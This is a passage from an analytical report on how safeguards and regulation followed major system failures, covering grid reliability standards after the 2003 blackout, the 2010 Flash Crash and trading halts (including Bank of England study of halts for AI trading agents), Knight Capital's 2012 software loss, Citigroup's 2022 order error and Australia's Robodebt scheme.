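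By 1998 both an advisory group to the Department of Energy and a panel convened by NERC had called for binding standards. The Senate passed a reliability bill in 2000, but the House did not. Supporters then put the proposal into broad energy bills, so its passage depended on other disputes. One of those bills stalled in the Senate in November 2003, three months after the blackout, largely because it would have protected the makers of a petrol additive from lawsuits.

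The Energy Policy Act became law in August 2005. It gave the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) authority to approve reliability standards and oversee their enforcement, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. FERC chose NERC to write the standards, and the first 83 became enforceable on 18 June 2007. This was 41 years and 7 months after the 1965 blackout, and 3 years and 10 months after the 2003 blackout.

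This report's definition supports the longer figure, because the 1965 blackout was the first serious cascading one. Voluntary standards were a reasonable experiment in the early years, so counting those years may be harsh. Counting from the outages of 1996, which shared several causes with the 2003 blackout, still gives a delay of about 11 years. Collingridge's explanation, resistance from an established industry, may account for the choice of self-regulation in the 1960s, but it fits the later years poorly because many in the industry and at NERC had by then come to support binding rules. Most of the later delay came from Congress, where few members opposed the proposal itself but other disputes repeatedly held it up.

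### What enforcement changed

The task force thought that clear, mandatory standards might have prevented the blackout from starting. Enforcing the existing standards would not have been enough. NERC had no standard for trees near power lines. FirstEnergy trimmed them on a five-year cycle, which was normal in the industry, so an inspector would have had little to object to. The 30-minute limit was also too long that afternoon. The Hanna–Juniper line failed 26 minutes after Harding–Chamberlin, when FirstEnergy still had four minutes left to comply.

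The new regime filled some of these gaps. It set minimum clearances between trees and major lines, and regulators used their power to fine Florida Power & Light, which agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout. The region has not had another blackout on the scale of 2003, but this is weak evidence of success because 38 years passed between the blackouts of 1965 and 2003 under voluntary standards. In September 2011, the loss of a single line in Arizona led within 11 minutes to a blackout affecting about 2.7 million customers in the south-west and Mexico. Federal and NERC investigators again found that operators could not see enough of their neighbours' networks.

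Europe also had binding grid rules when Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published the final report of a 49-member expert panel the following March. The panel blamed many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control, and generators that disconnected in quick succession. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, it was the first blackout in continental Europe to involve a cascade of generator disconnections together with rising voltage. In Ohio in 2003, the voltage had fallen. Digital Substation's *How a 90-Second Cascade Blacked Out the Iberian Peninsula* puts the collapse at 90 seconds, again too short a time for people to respond.

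Perrow's theory predicts that a system with improved safeguards will fail in some new way, and the Iberian grid did. But the failure was preventable. According to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026), the panel considered its recommendations easy to carry out because the technology was ready to use. Digital Substation notes that there were also too few sensors for the investigators to fully reconstruct the oscillations in the minutes before the collapse. Binding rules can make companies meet a standard, but they do little about hazards that the standard doesn't cover or that nobody is measuring.

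The same limitation applies to data centres in North America. In July 2024, after a fault on a power line in northern Virginia, data centres there switched about 1,500 MW of demand to their own backup supplies in less than two minutes. They did this to protect their computers, but a sudden loss of demand can push the grid's voltage and frequency too high. NERC (2026) acknowledges that planning studies did not predict the load losses it has investigated. In September 2025 it recommended better practices to utilities and grid operators. According to *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, the stronger alert NERC issued on 4 May 2026, the replies showed that these organisations generally lacked sufficient processes for handling the risk.

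That alert lists seven "Essential Actions", but they are not mandatory and nobody faces a penalty for ignoring them, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). Recipients only had to acknowledge the alert and answer 33 questions by a deadline in August. Yet NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) warns that these drops and oscillations occur within seconds and leave "little or no room for real-time responses", so protection has to be in place beforehand.

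The alert went to grid companies, but much of the equipment that causes the sudden drops belongs to the data centres. Data centre operators typically do not even have to share data about sharp power swings, according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of 'significant risks' to grid*. NERC proposes in its *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) to register large computing loads as a new category of company subject to its standards. Any mandatory standards for them would still need FERC's approval. This time the regulator already has the power to enforce such rules, so the delay should be far shorter than the one after 1965. But in July 2026, two years after the Virginia incident, NERC was still working towards mandatory standards.

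## The stock market crash of 6 May 2010 and the redesign of trading halts

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell a further 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. A few securities briefly traded for a penny and others for $100,000. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, both investigated what became known as the Flash Crash. Their staffs completed the main account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), that September.

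After the 2003 blackout, regulators had to wait two years for Congress to give them power over the grid. The SEC already had power over the stock exchanges and approved the first new rule five weeks after the crash. Regulators and exchanges then spent about seven years extending the new rules and correcting their side effects.

### A sell order paced by volume

The E-Mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Investors use it to bet on the whole market or to protect themselves against a fall. It trades only electronically, on an exchange owned by CME Group, and one contract was worth about $55,000 in May 2010. Worries about Greek government debt had unsettled traders all day on 6 May, and by 2:30 pm the buy orders waiting in the E-Mini market had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

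At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. The staff report does not name the company, but officials identified it as Waddell & Reed, of Kansas, according to a New York Times article reproduced in *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% as many contracts as had been traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". In an earlier sale of at least this size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. This time the whole sale took 20 minutes.

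A program that paces its sale by volume sells more slowly when the market is quiet. This is cautious only if heavy trading means there are many willing buyers. If fast traders are only passing the same contracts to one another, volume rises without any new buyers, and the program sells faster.

The table uses an invented example to show the size of the effect. Other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and the program starts selling in the second minute. In one market, each contract the program sells goes straight to a buyer who keeps it. In the other, each contract changes hands ten times before reaching such a buyer.

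| Minute | Sold, if each contract trades once | Total volume | Sold, if each contract trades ten times | Total volume |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 900 | 10,900 | 900 | 19,000 |
| 3 | 981 | 10,981 | 1,710 | 27,100 |
| 4 | 988 | 10,988 | 2,439 | 34,390 |
| 5 | 989 | 10,989 | 3,095 | 40,951 |
| 6 | 989 | 10,989 | 3,686 | 46,856 |

With ten trades per contract, the program is selling four times as fast by the sixth minute, although no other investor has changed plans. In general, if B is the other investors' volume and n is the number of times each contract changes hands:

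volume this minute = B + 0.09 × n × volume last minute

If n is below about 11 (1 divided by 0.09), volume eventually levels off. In the ten-trade example, it does so at 100,000 contracts a minute. If n is higher than about 11, volume keeps growing until something else stops it.

The real program did speed up, selling about 35,000 contracts in its first 13 minutes (2,700 a minute) and the other 40,000 in roughly the next six (6,700 a minute). Much of the extra market volume came from other people's trading, so the example exaggerates how much the program was reacting to its own sales.

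### From the futures market to individual shares

High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade very rapidly and hold little at any one time, bought many of the first contracts. They built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them from 2:41 through 2:44 pm. The E-Mini's price fell by about 3% in those four minutes. Other firms bought the cheaper futures and sold the matching shares, a normally profitable trade that keeps the two markets in line, and their selling spread the fall to the stock market.

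Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Waiting buy orders had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7% in 15 seconds.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard on the exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. According to *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the safeguard was meant to keep a chain of automatic sell orders from pushing the price outside a permitted range, which for the E-Mini was six index points in either direction. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades. It then reopened trading with the same auction procedure it used each morning. Prices steadied and soon began to rise.

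The mutual fund's program kept selling until about 2:51 pm, faster than before, while prices climbed. The same kind of selling was therefore harmless once buyers had returned. The pause gave them time to return. It began about four and a half minutes after the steep fall did, without anyone having to recognise the problem or decide to act.

Individual shares had no equivalent safeguard across all the exchanges, and many collapsed while the E-Mini was recovering. Trading firms had programmed their own systems to stop when prices moved too far so that staff could check what was happening, and many did stop at about 2:45 pm. Staff then had to work out whether the price data were wrong, how much their firm had at risk, and whether the exchanges would later cancel trades and leave the firm with unplanned holdings. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. A significant number of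 firms withdrew from the market, and some of those that switched to manual trading could follow only a few securities because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

Each firm's precaution was sensible, but together the precautions removed most of the buyers. This resembles the failures Perrow described. It also resembles those Bainbridge described, because control passed from the machines to people when the job was hardest. Orders to sell at any price then reached stub quotes, which are token offers at absurd prices, such as a penny, that firms posted only to meet a duty to keep quoting.

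By about 3:00 pm most prices were back to normal. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, more than 98% of the shares sold had traded within 10% of their 2:40 pm price. But more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, many of them for ordinary investors, were at least 60% away from that price. The exchanges cancelled those trades that evening. An investor who had sold at half the 2:40 pm price did not meet the 60% cut-off, so the trade stood and the investor had to bear the loss.

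### The dispute over the cause

The staff report treats the 75,000-contract sale as the trigger and says it did so much damage because traders were nervous and liquidity was thinning. CME Group (2010) objected the day after the report came out. It said the sale made up only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume and less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes before the low, and that more than half of the order went through while the market was rising.

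These figures are probably accurate, but they are weaker evidence than CME suggested, because so much of the total volume consisted of the same contracts being traded repeatedly. A better comparison is with investors who meant to keep their positions. Between 2:32 and 2:45 pm, the sellers among them sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while the buyers bought about 50,000. The program sold 35,000, more than the gap of 30,000. This doesn't prove that the gap would have closed without the program, because some buyers came only for the lower prices. The program's low share of volume in the steepest minutes also fits its design. It based its sales on the previous minute's volume, so if volume doubled within a minute, a program with a 9% target would make only 4.5% of current sales.

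CME's objection does support the weaker claim that the order was legitimate and would probably have caused little trouble on a calmer day. Traders had completed two single-day sell programs at least as large in the previous twelve months without a comparable crash. CME also had a reason to play down the order, because it ran the market where the fall began.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relation between high-frequency traders' buying and price changes was statistically the same during the crash as on the three days before it, which does not support the popular belief that these traders panicked. They used the exchange's record of every E-Mini trade from 3 to 6 May, which covered more than 15,000 accounts, and classed the 16 most active intermediary accounts as high-frequency traders. The combined holdings of these 16 accounts did not exceed about 4,000 contracts on any of the four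 days, so they could not have absorbed a gap of 30,000.

High-frequency traders may have made the crash worse even though they did not panic. In a 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by getting ahead of slower participants. The staff report drew on an early version of this study, so the two are not fully independent. The study also covers only futures.

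In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen offer "suggestive evidence" that trading between markets broke down, so that the large seller could reach only the buyers on its own exchange. They add in INSEAD Knowledge that the shares whose prices first stopped matching across exchanges were also the first to crash. Their account is compatible with the staff's, since it helps explain why one sale met so few buyers.

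In April 2015 the US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-Minis from his parents' house in west London. They accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply and demand by placing orders he intended to cancel. They alleged that on 6 May 2010 his false sell orders were worth up to $200 million and made up at least a fifth of all sell orders waiting in the market. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

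The plea shows that Sarao manipulated prices, but not that he caused the crash. He had used the same method on many other days without a crash. The authorities say he cancelled his false orders at about 2:40 pm, just before the steepest fall. At most, he probably weakened an already weak market. CME Group (2015) responded to the charges by repeating that the futures market had not caused the crash. It also claimed that the regulators had agreed, which is hard to reconcile with their staffs' report.

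Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, wrote in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit", and on this evidence he was right. The sale was the most likely trigger, but the lack of buyers turned it into a crash. Regulators took almost five years to charge a trader they blamed for part of the crash, but the five-second pause had worked without anyone knowing the cause.

### Trading halts from 1988 to 2020

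A circuit breaker is an automatic rule that halts activity when a preset limit is crossed. US exchanges adopted circuit breakers for the whole market in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones index of leading shares lost 22.6% in a single day. By 2010, a 10% fall in the Dow stopped trading for an hour if it happened before 2:00 pm, for half an hour if it happened between 2:00 and 2:30, and not at all after 2:30. On 6 May the Dow reached its lowest point shortly before 2:50 pm, when it was down about 9%. The limit was too high to stop the crash, and even a slightly deeper fall would have come too late in the day to trigger a halt. The rule suited a decline lasting hours, like the one in 1987.

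On 10 June 2010 the SEC approved a pause for individual shares. If a share in the S&P 500 moved 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped everywhere for five minutes. The SEC acted very fast for a regulator, partly because the failure was public and parts of the industry wanted common rules. CME Group had urged regulators to require short pauses and abolish stub quotes. But the pause began only after a trade at a bad price, so a single mistaken trade could set it off, as happened to shares in the Washington Post Company within a week. In November 2010 the SEC approved a ban on stub quotes. It also adopted the market access rule, which required brokers to check orders before they reached an exchange and would soon be tested by Knight Capital's loss.

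Price bands replaced the individual pauses from April 2013. They block any trade too far from the share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies' shares, the limit is 5% during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. At the same time, exchanges lowered the first limit for a market-wide halt to a 7% fall in the S&P 500. The index fell as much as about 8.6% on 6 May 2010, so the new limit would have stopped trading that afternoon.

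The price bands also failed on 24 August 2015, when US markets opened sharply lower after heavy selling in China. The exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 securities, most of them exchange-traded funds. A share in such a fund represents a basket of other shares. Its price normally stays close to the value of the basket because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning many of the underlying shares had not opened or were paused, so traders could neither value the funds reliably nor offset the risk of buying them. They held back, the funds fell much further than the shares they owned, and the price bands then halted trading in the funds. Some funds reopened far from a sensible price and were immediately paused again.

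The bands had prevented trades at a penny, but pausing each security separately broke the links between securities that depended on one another. The same problem had occurred in 2010, when one market stopped and related markets did not, but this time the safeguard caused it. The exchanges changed the procedure in 2016 and 2017. If a share does not open with a trade, its bands now start from the previous day's closing price. After a pause, the share's main exchange must reopen it with an auction, extending the pause and widening the permitted price range until buy and sell orders can be matched. The other exchanges must wait for that auction.

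Badly chosen limits can speed up a fall in prices. In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide pause after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Because the two limits were so close together, anyone who still wanted to sell after the pause had a strong reason to hurry before the market closed. The market hit both limits on the rule's first day and again three days later, when trading lasted less than half an hour. Regulators suspended the rule after four trading days.

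In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the American market-wide halt had its first real test since its redesign. The S&P 500 fell 7% on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, and each time trading stopped for 15 minutes and resumed without the disorder of 2015. The index still closed 12% lower on 16 March. Investors had good reason to sell that month, and a halt can only give them time to think. The four halts show that the mechanism works reliably, but they don't show that it would contain another crash like that of 2010.

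Each version of the rules was partly a narrow fix that addressed the last failure and left some weakness for the next one to expose. Even so, market rules have improved faster than the grid's voluntary standards did. A market failure leaves a complete record of trades, and the SEC can require every exchange to change its rules at once.

### Halts for AI trading agents

The Bank of England is now considering whether AI agents need something similar. In a letter that lawmakers published in April 2026, it rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), the Bank said it was working with other countries' authorities to test whether AI agents would herd, meaning many would make the same trades at the same time.

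In a speech that June, *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said that trading firms currently use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly (Breeden, 2026). If agents respond alike to the same event, they could make price swings worse in a crisis. The Bank is running experimental simulations with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding.

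Breeden said the simulations could explore whether markets are already resilient enough, whether developers could build public policy goals into the agents' objectives, and whether regulators might need "circuit breakers or kill switches" to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She did not propose a rule. Seers nevertheless saw a potential shift in the Reuters report *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient. Breeden also said that relying on a person to approve every action by an agent was "unlikely to be realistic", and the experience of the 2010 crash supports her view.

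A market-wide circuit breaker stops everyone from trading and is triggered by prices, so nobody has to know which orders came from an AI model or whether the model was faulty. It also gives buyers time to return before trading resumes. A kill switch that removed only the AI agents would leave everyone else trading without them. If the agents had become a large share of the buyers, switching them off could repeat what happened to individual shares at 2:45 pm on 6 May 2010. The agents might also withdraw together without a regulator's order if their developers had given them similar limits. The Bank's simulations could test for both problems before firms let such agents trade on a large scale.

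## Knight Capital: a faulty software release in August 2012

When US stock markets opened on 1 August 2012, a program at Knight Capital, a broker in New Jersey, began sending millions of unintended orders. Knight took 45 minutes to stop it and lost more than $460 million. The firm handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares, and within a week it needed a $400 million rescue from a group of investors. After the 2010 crash, the SEC had adopted a rule to prevent this kind of accident, and the rule already applied to Knight.

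Most of what follows comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled its case against the firm. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them. The SEC also had some interest in blaming the firm rather than its own rule, but the technical account is detailed and does not depend on who was to blame.

### The server that kept the old code

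Knight's order router, SMARS, took in customers' orders ("parent" orders) and sent each one to the exchanges as one or more smaller "child" orders. Power Peg was an old function of this router. The fault took nine years to build up:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. Power Peg relied on a counter that added up the shares traded so far and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. If anything switched Power Peg on again, it would keep sending orders indefinitely.
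3. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the old code at the same time.
4. From 27 July Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

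The same flag now activated the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Small faults, each harmless alone, had combined much as Perrow's theory predicts. But a second person could have caught the problem simply by comparing the eight servers.

Knight released the code in stages, unlike the companies behind the worldwide updates of 2024 and 2025. The stages probably revealed nothing because the new code had no real orders to handle until the exchange's programme opened on the last day.

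### Ninety minutes of emails

At about 8:01 am, Knight's systems began processing orders for pre-market trading, and one system started sending staff automated emails that named SMARS and reported the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

The emails gave Knight nearly an hour and a half to find the eighth server before it did any damage. Their meaning was less clear than it seems in hindsight, because someone who knew that Knight wanted to get rid of Power Peg might have read "disabled" as good news. Still, an error message about a function that nobody had used for nine years was worth investigating on the morning of a new release, but nobody at Knight was responsible for checking the emails.

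In the 45 minutes after the open, Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 trades per order on average and about 1,500 a second. At first it ran only on the eighth server. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this to SMARS. Leveson's theory describes this kind of missing feedback.

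Senior staff saw large positions building up in an account as soon as the market opened, but they could not tell where the positions came from because the account held unmatched trades from several sources. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians searched for the cause while SMARS kept trading.

Knight's staff then removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Undoing the latest change is a sensible first response to most software faults, but it made this one worse. Incoming orders still carried the flag, and without the new code the flag switched on Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC does not give the time of this step, so how much of the loss it caused is unknown.

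Disconnecting SMARS would have been safer. Some customers' orders would have gone unfilled, but a broker can simply shut off its router. SMARS carried roughly 1% of US share trading, so stopping it alone was unlikely to cause the kind of shortage of buyers that occurred when many firms withdrew at once in 2010.

### Why people could not enforce the limit

By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold short $3.15 billion of others, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy back. These positions totalled $6.65 billion and had accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit.

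$6.65 billion ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $148 million a minute ≈ $2.5 million a second

At the average rate, the account would have passed its limit in about 0.8 seconds. Trading may have been slower at first, when only one server was at fault, but even at a tenth of that rate, passing the limit would have taken about eight seconds.

The loss averaged about $10 million a minute ($460 million ÷ 45), but the rate was not steady. The position grew during the 45 minutes, and the final loss depended on the prices Knight got when it traded out. The Global Treasurer's *Knight Capital Suffers US$440m Trading Loss from Software Glitch* (2012) reproduces the firm's statement that it had traded out of the entire position and realised a loss, then estimated at $440 million.

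The final loss was about 6.9% of the position. If Knight had stopped sooner, it would have had a smaller position to dispose of, and perhaps would have lost a smaller percentage of it, because large trades push prices against the trader. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading while the price moved by more than 10%. The table shows the estimated loss under two simple assumptions. In the third column, the loss is always 6.9% of the position. In the fourth, the percentage grows in proportion to the position, so the loss grows with the square of the time.

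| Time until orders stop | Position at the average rate | Loss at a constant 6.9% | Loss if the percentage grows with the position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 second | $2.5 million | $170,000 | Under $100 |
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million | $0.2 million |
| 5 minutes | $739 million | $51 million | $6 million |
| 15 minutes | $2.2 billion | $153 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million | $460 million |

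If Knight had stopped sooner, its losses would probably have fallen between the two columns. On either assumption, stopping after 15 minutes would have saved at least $300 million.

Knight's main risk-monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions only after trades had happened. It gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, and its reports that morning were inaccurate. A better screen would have helped only a little, because even if an attentive supervisor had taken one minute to confirm a problem and another to disconnect the router, the position would have reached about $300 million, 150 times the limit.

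If a firm can exceed a limit in a second, the program has to enforce that limit automatically, by checking it before sending each order and stopping if the order would exceed it. Comparing the orders entering SMARS with those leaving it would also have caught the fault. Knight had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for SMARS.

### Compliance on paper

The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, covers brokers with direct access to the exchanges. It requires controls that block erroneous or duplicate orders and orders that would take the firm past a preset capital limit. The broker must also review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply. The rule took effect in July 2011, with some requirements delayed until 30 November, so the full rule had applied for at least eight months when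 Knight failed. The SEC's speed in making the rule did not help Knight, which wrongly believed it was complying.

Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls before the rule took effect and found them sufficient. The review consisted largely of listing the existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended, so it could not identify controls that were missing. The reviewers did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that PMON could not block an order.

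The later reviews had the same gap. Staff disagreed about whether some procedures required them to judge the controls or only to record that they existed. They also spent much of their time correcting the firm's written description of its controls, which was still incomplete a year after the deadline.

In March 2012 the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when he should have certified that its controls did comply. The SEC counted this as a violation but accepted that it was a drafting error. He and the eight senior employees who had signed similar statements for him believed that the firm complied, so the correct wording would not have changed what happened on 1 August.

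The rule requires "reasonably designed" controls and lets each firm judge first what is reasonable. This is sensible because brokers' systems differ and a fixed list of controls would soon be out of date, but a firm that has overlooked a risk will overlook it again when it checks its own compliance. When it announced the penalty, the SEC (2013) called the Knight case its first enforcement action under the rule, so firms had no earlier penalties from which to learn what the SEC would consider inadequate.

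### The $7.5 million precursor

Knight had a warning ten months earlier, from an error that cost it much less. One weekend in October 2011, it rehearsed disaster recovery using test data. When trading began on Monday, one desk's system was still using that data to generate price quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

The firm restricted that system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a check of the test data to the checklist for such rehearsals. All three changes made sense, but none could have affected SMARS. The two failures had different technical causes, but in both an automated system traded on a mistake and Knight had no general control to stop it. The SEC concluded that Knight had limited itself to changes "designed to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring".

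The market access rule required Knight to review whether its controls were effective overall, even if a broader review would take time and money and the $7.5 million loss in October seemed tolerable for a firm of its size. That loss was direct evidence that the controls were not effective. Knight did not even add the desk responsible to the written description of its controls until July 2012, nine months after the loss.

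### The penalty and later rules

Knight paid the SEC a $12 million penalty, about 2.6% of its loss, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and risk controls. It also lost its independence when it merged with GETCO, another trading firm, in July 2013. Knight's market losses had already hurt it far more than the SEC's penalty did, so the penalty probably gave other firms little extra reason to improve their controls.

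In March 2013 the SEC proposed Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity (Regulation SCI), partly in response to Knight's failure, according to Mondaq. Organisations covered by the rule must have written policies for keeping their systems working, correct faults promptly, report them to the SEC, and carry out an objective review every year. Such a review might have exposed the gaps that Knight's own reviews missed. However, the final rule of November 2014 covers only about 44 organisations, chiefly exchanges, clearing agencies and the larger alternative trading systems. It does not cover brokers in general.

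The SEC's chair asked her staff to consider extending such requirements to brokers and others (Gibson Dunn, 2014). The SEC proposed to cover more firms in April 2023, but LexBlog's *SEC Formally Withdraws Various Proposed Rules* (2025) lists that proposal among those the SEC withdrew in June 2025. Knight's failure had helped to prompt the rule, but almost thirteen years later the rule still did not cover order routers like Knight's.

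### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the one for their value, which created a basket worth $444 billion. Because a price feed was down, the system used a price of −1, so the box that the trader checked showed −58,000,000, roughly the expected number.

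The system then put 711 warnings in a window that showed 18 at a time. Traders could override most of them, and this trader did so without scrolling down. Another window showed the value of the remaining orders as $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in 14 minutes and lost $48 million.

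Blocks that traders could not override stopped $248 billion of orders that day, while warnings that they could override stopped none. The selling program also spread its orders over the day, which slowed the harm, and other automatic controls suspended many of those orders. Two teams were supposed to be watching, but the trader noticed the problem first and cancelled the order. One of the teams sent an email about it 20 minutes later.

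Citigroup's New York desk had used a block on the total value of a basket since May 2013, nine months after Knight's failure. The block would have stopped the whole erroneous order in London, but the bank had never installed it there. London had one within eleven days of the error, so the obstacle was evidently not technical.

An incident a year earlier, in May 2021, was even more like Knight's. A client's order set off about 600 orders a second, and an exchange noticed before Citigroup did. Staff cancelled the order 18 minutes later, by which time the system had generated 1,066,493 child orders. At 600 a second that takes about half an hour, so the fault had probably been running for more than ten minutes before the exchange noticed. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, traced the fault in its *Final Notice* (2024) to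 a change made in January 2021. Staff had switched off a check they considered redundant, and a software bug also switched off the control against duplicate orders.

In August 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors reported that nobody in the region was monitoring traders who overrode warnings, and that mistaken orders might disrupt the market as a result. That month the regulator, which had been raising concerns about Citigroup's controls since 2018, wrote to firms about the importance of automatic blocks on large trades. The bank fixed most of the problems that its auditors and compliance staff had identified, but 21 months after the August 2020 warnings, traders on the London desk could still override its only limit on the total value of a basket.

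The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million in May 2024. The fine was larger than the bank's loss on the trades, which made it a stronger deterrent than Knight's penalty, but it came two years after the error. According to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the Prudential Regulation Authority, it was that regulator's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. The case shows that a large firm could have the right control on one desk for nine years without extending it to another. We cannot judge from one bank's failure how well the industry learned from Knight, because firms that installed good limits have had no such accidents to investigate.

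## Robodebt: automated welfare debts in Australia, 2015–2020

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system to look for people it had overpaid in welfare benefits and to demand the money back. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. These totals come from *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the Federal Court judgment that approved the first settlement of a class action.

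Robodebt's software did what its designers intended, unlike Knight Capital's router, so no engineer could have found the problem by looking for a bug. The fullest account comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry. It obtained more than 958,000 government documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

### How averaging created debts

Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, but the tax office's income figures usually covered a much longer period. Robodebt divided the tax office's figure evenly among the fortnights in that period, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

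Take an invented student who receives benefits from July to December, then finishes the course and earns $2,000 a fortnight from January to June. The Australian tax year runs from July to June, so the tax office records $26,000 for the year. Suppose that the full benefit is $550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. (The real rules were more complicated.)

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
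| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual income | $0 | $2,000 |
| Benefit paid | $550 | None claimed |
| Income after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | $100 | None claimed |
| Apparent overpayment | $450 | None |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment comes to $5,850. The student reported everything accurately and owes nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but people with steady full-time wages seldom need these benefits. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the commission, makes this point in an article for Austaxpolicy. He adds that students were especially at risk because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

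The mismatch between the two sets of records was a fair reason to ask about the person's income. The welfare agency had no record of earnings and the tax office had a record of $26,000, a difference that either fraud or a new job could explain. But Robodebt used the averaged figure as the person's actual income whenever the person did not supply a better one.

Some of the people the scheme pursued had been overpaid. One category in the later settlement covers people whose debts, when officials recalculated them properly, were at least as large as the sums already recovered. The government claimed the $1.763 billion without a valid basis, but people did owe some of it.

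### What automation changed

The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits, had averaged incomes before, but the commission found that DHS had never done so in the way it now proposed. Under the older process, staff reviewed discrepancies by hand and could ask an employer for pay records. After pilots in 2015, DHS moved the process online in September 2016, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

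Recipients now received a letter asking them to confirm or correct the tax office's figure. If they did not reply, or could not supply enough detail, the system calculated a debt from the average. DHS could then recover the debt from future benefits, a tax refund or a bank account, and no member of staff had to look at the case first.

Recipients had to prove that they owed nothing, which was often hard. The scheme covered years as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), so a person could need payslips from a casual job they had left six years earlier. Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes letters with no phone number and demands for old payslips and bank statements.

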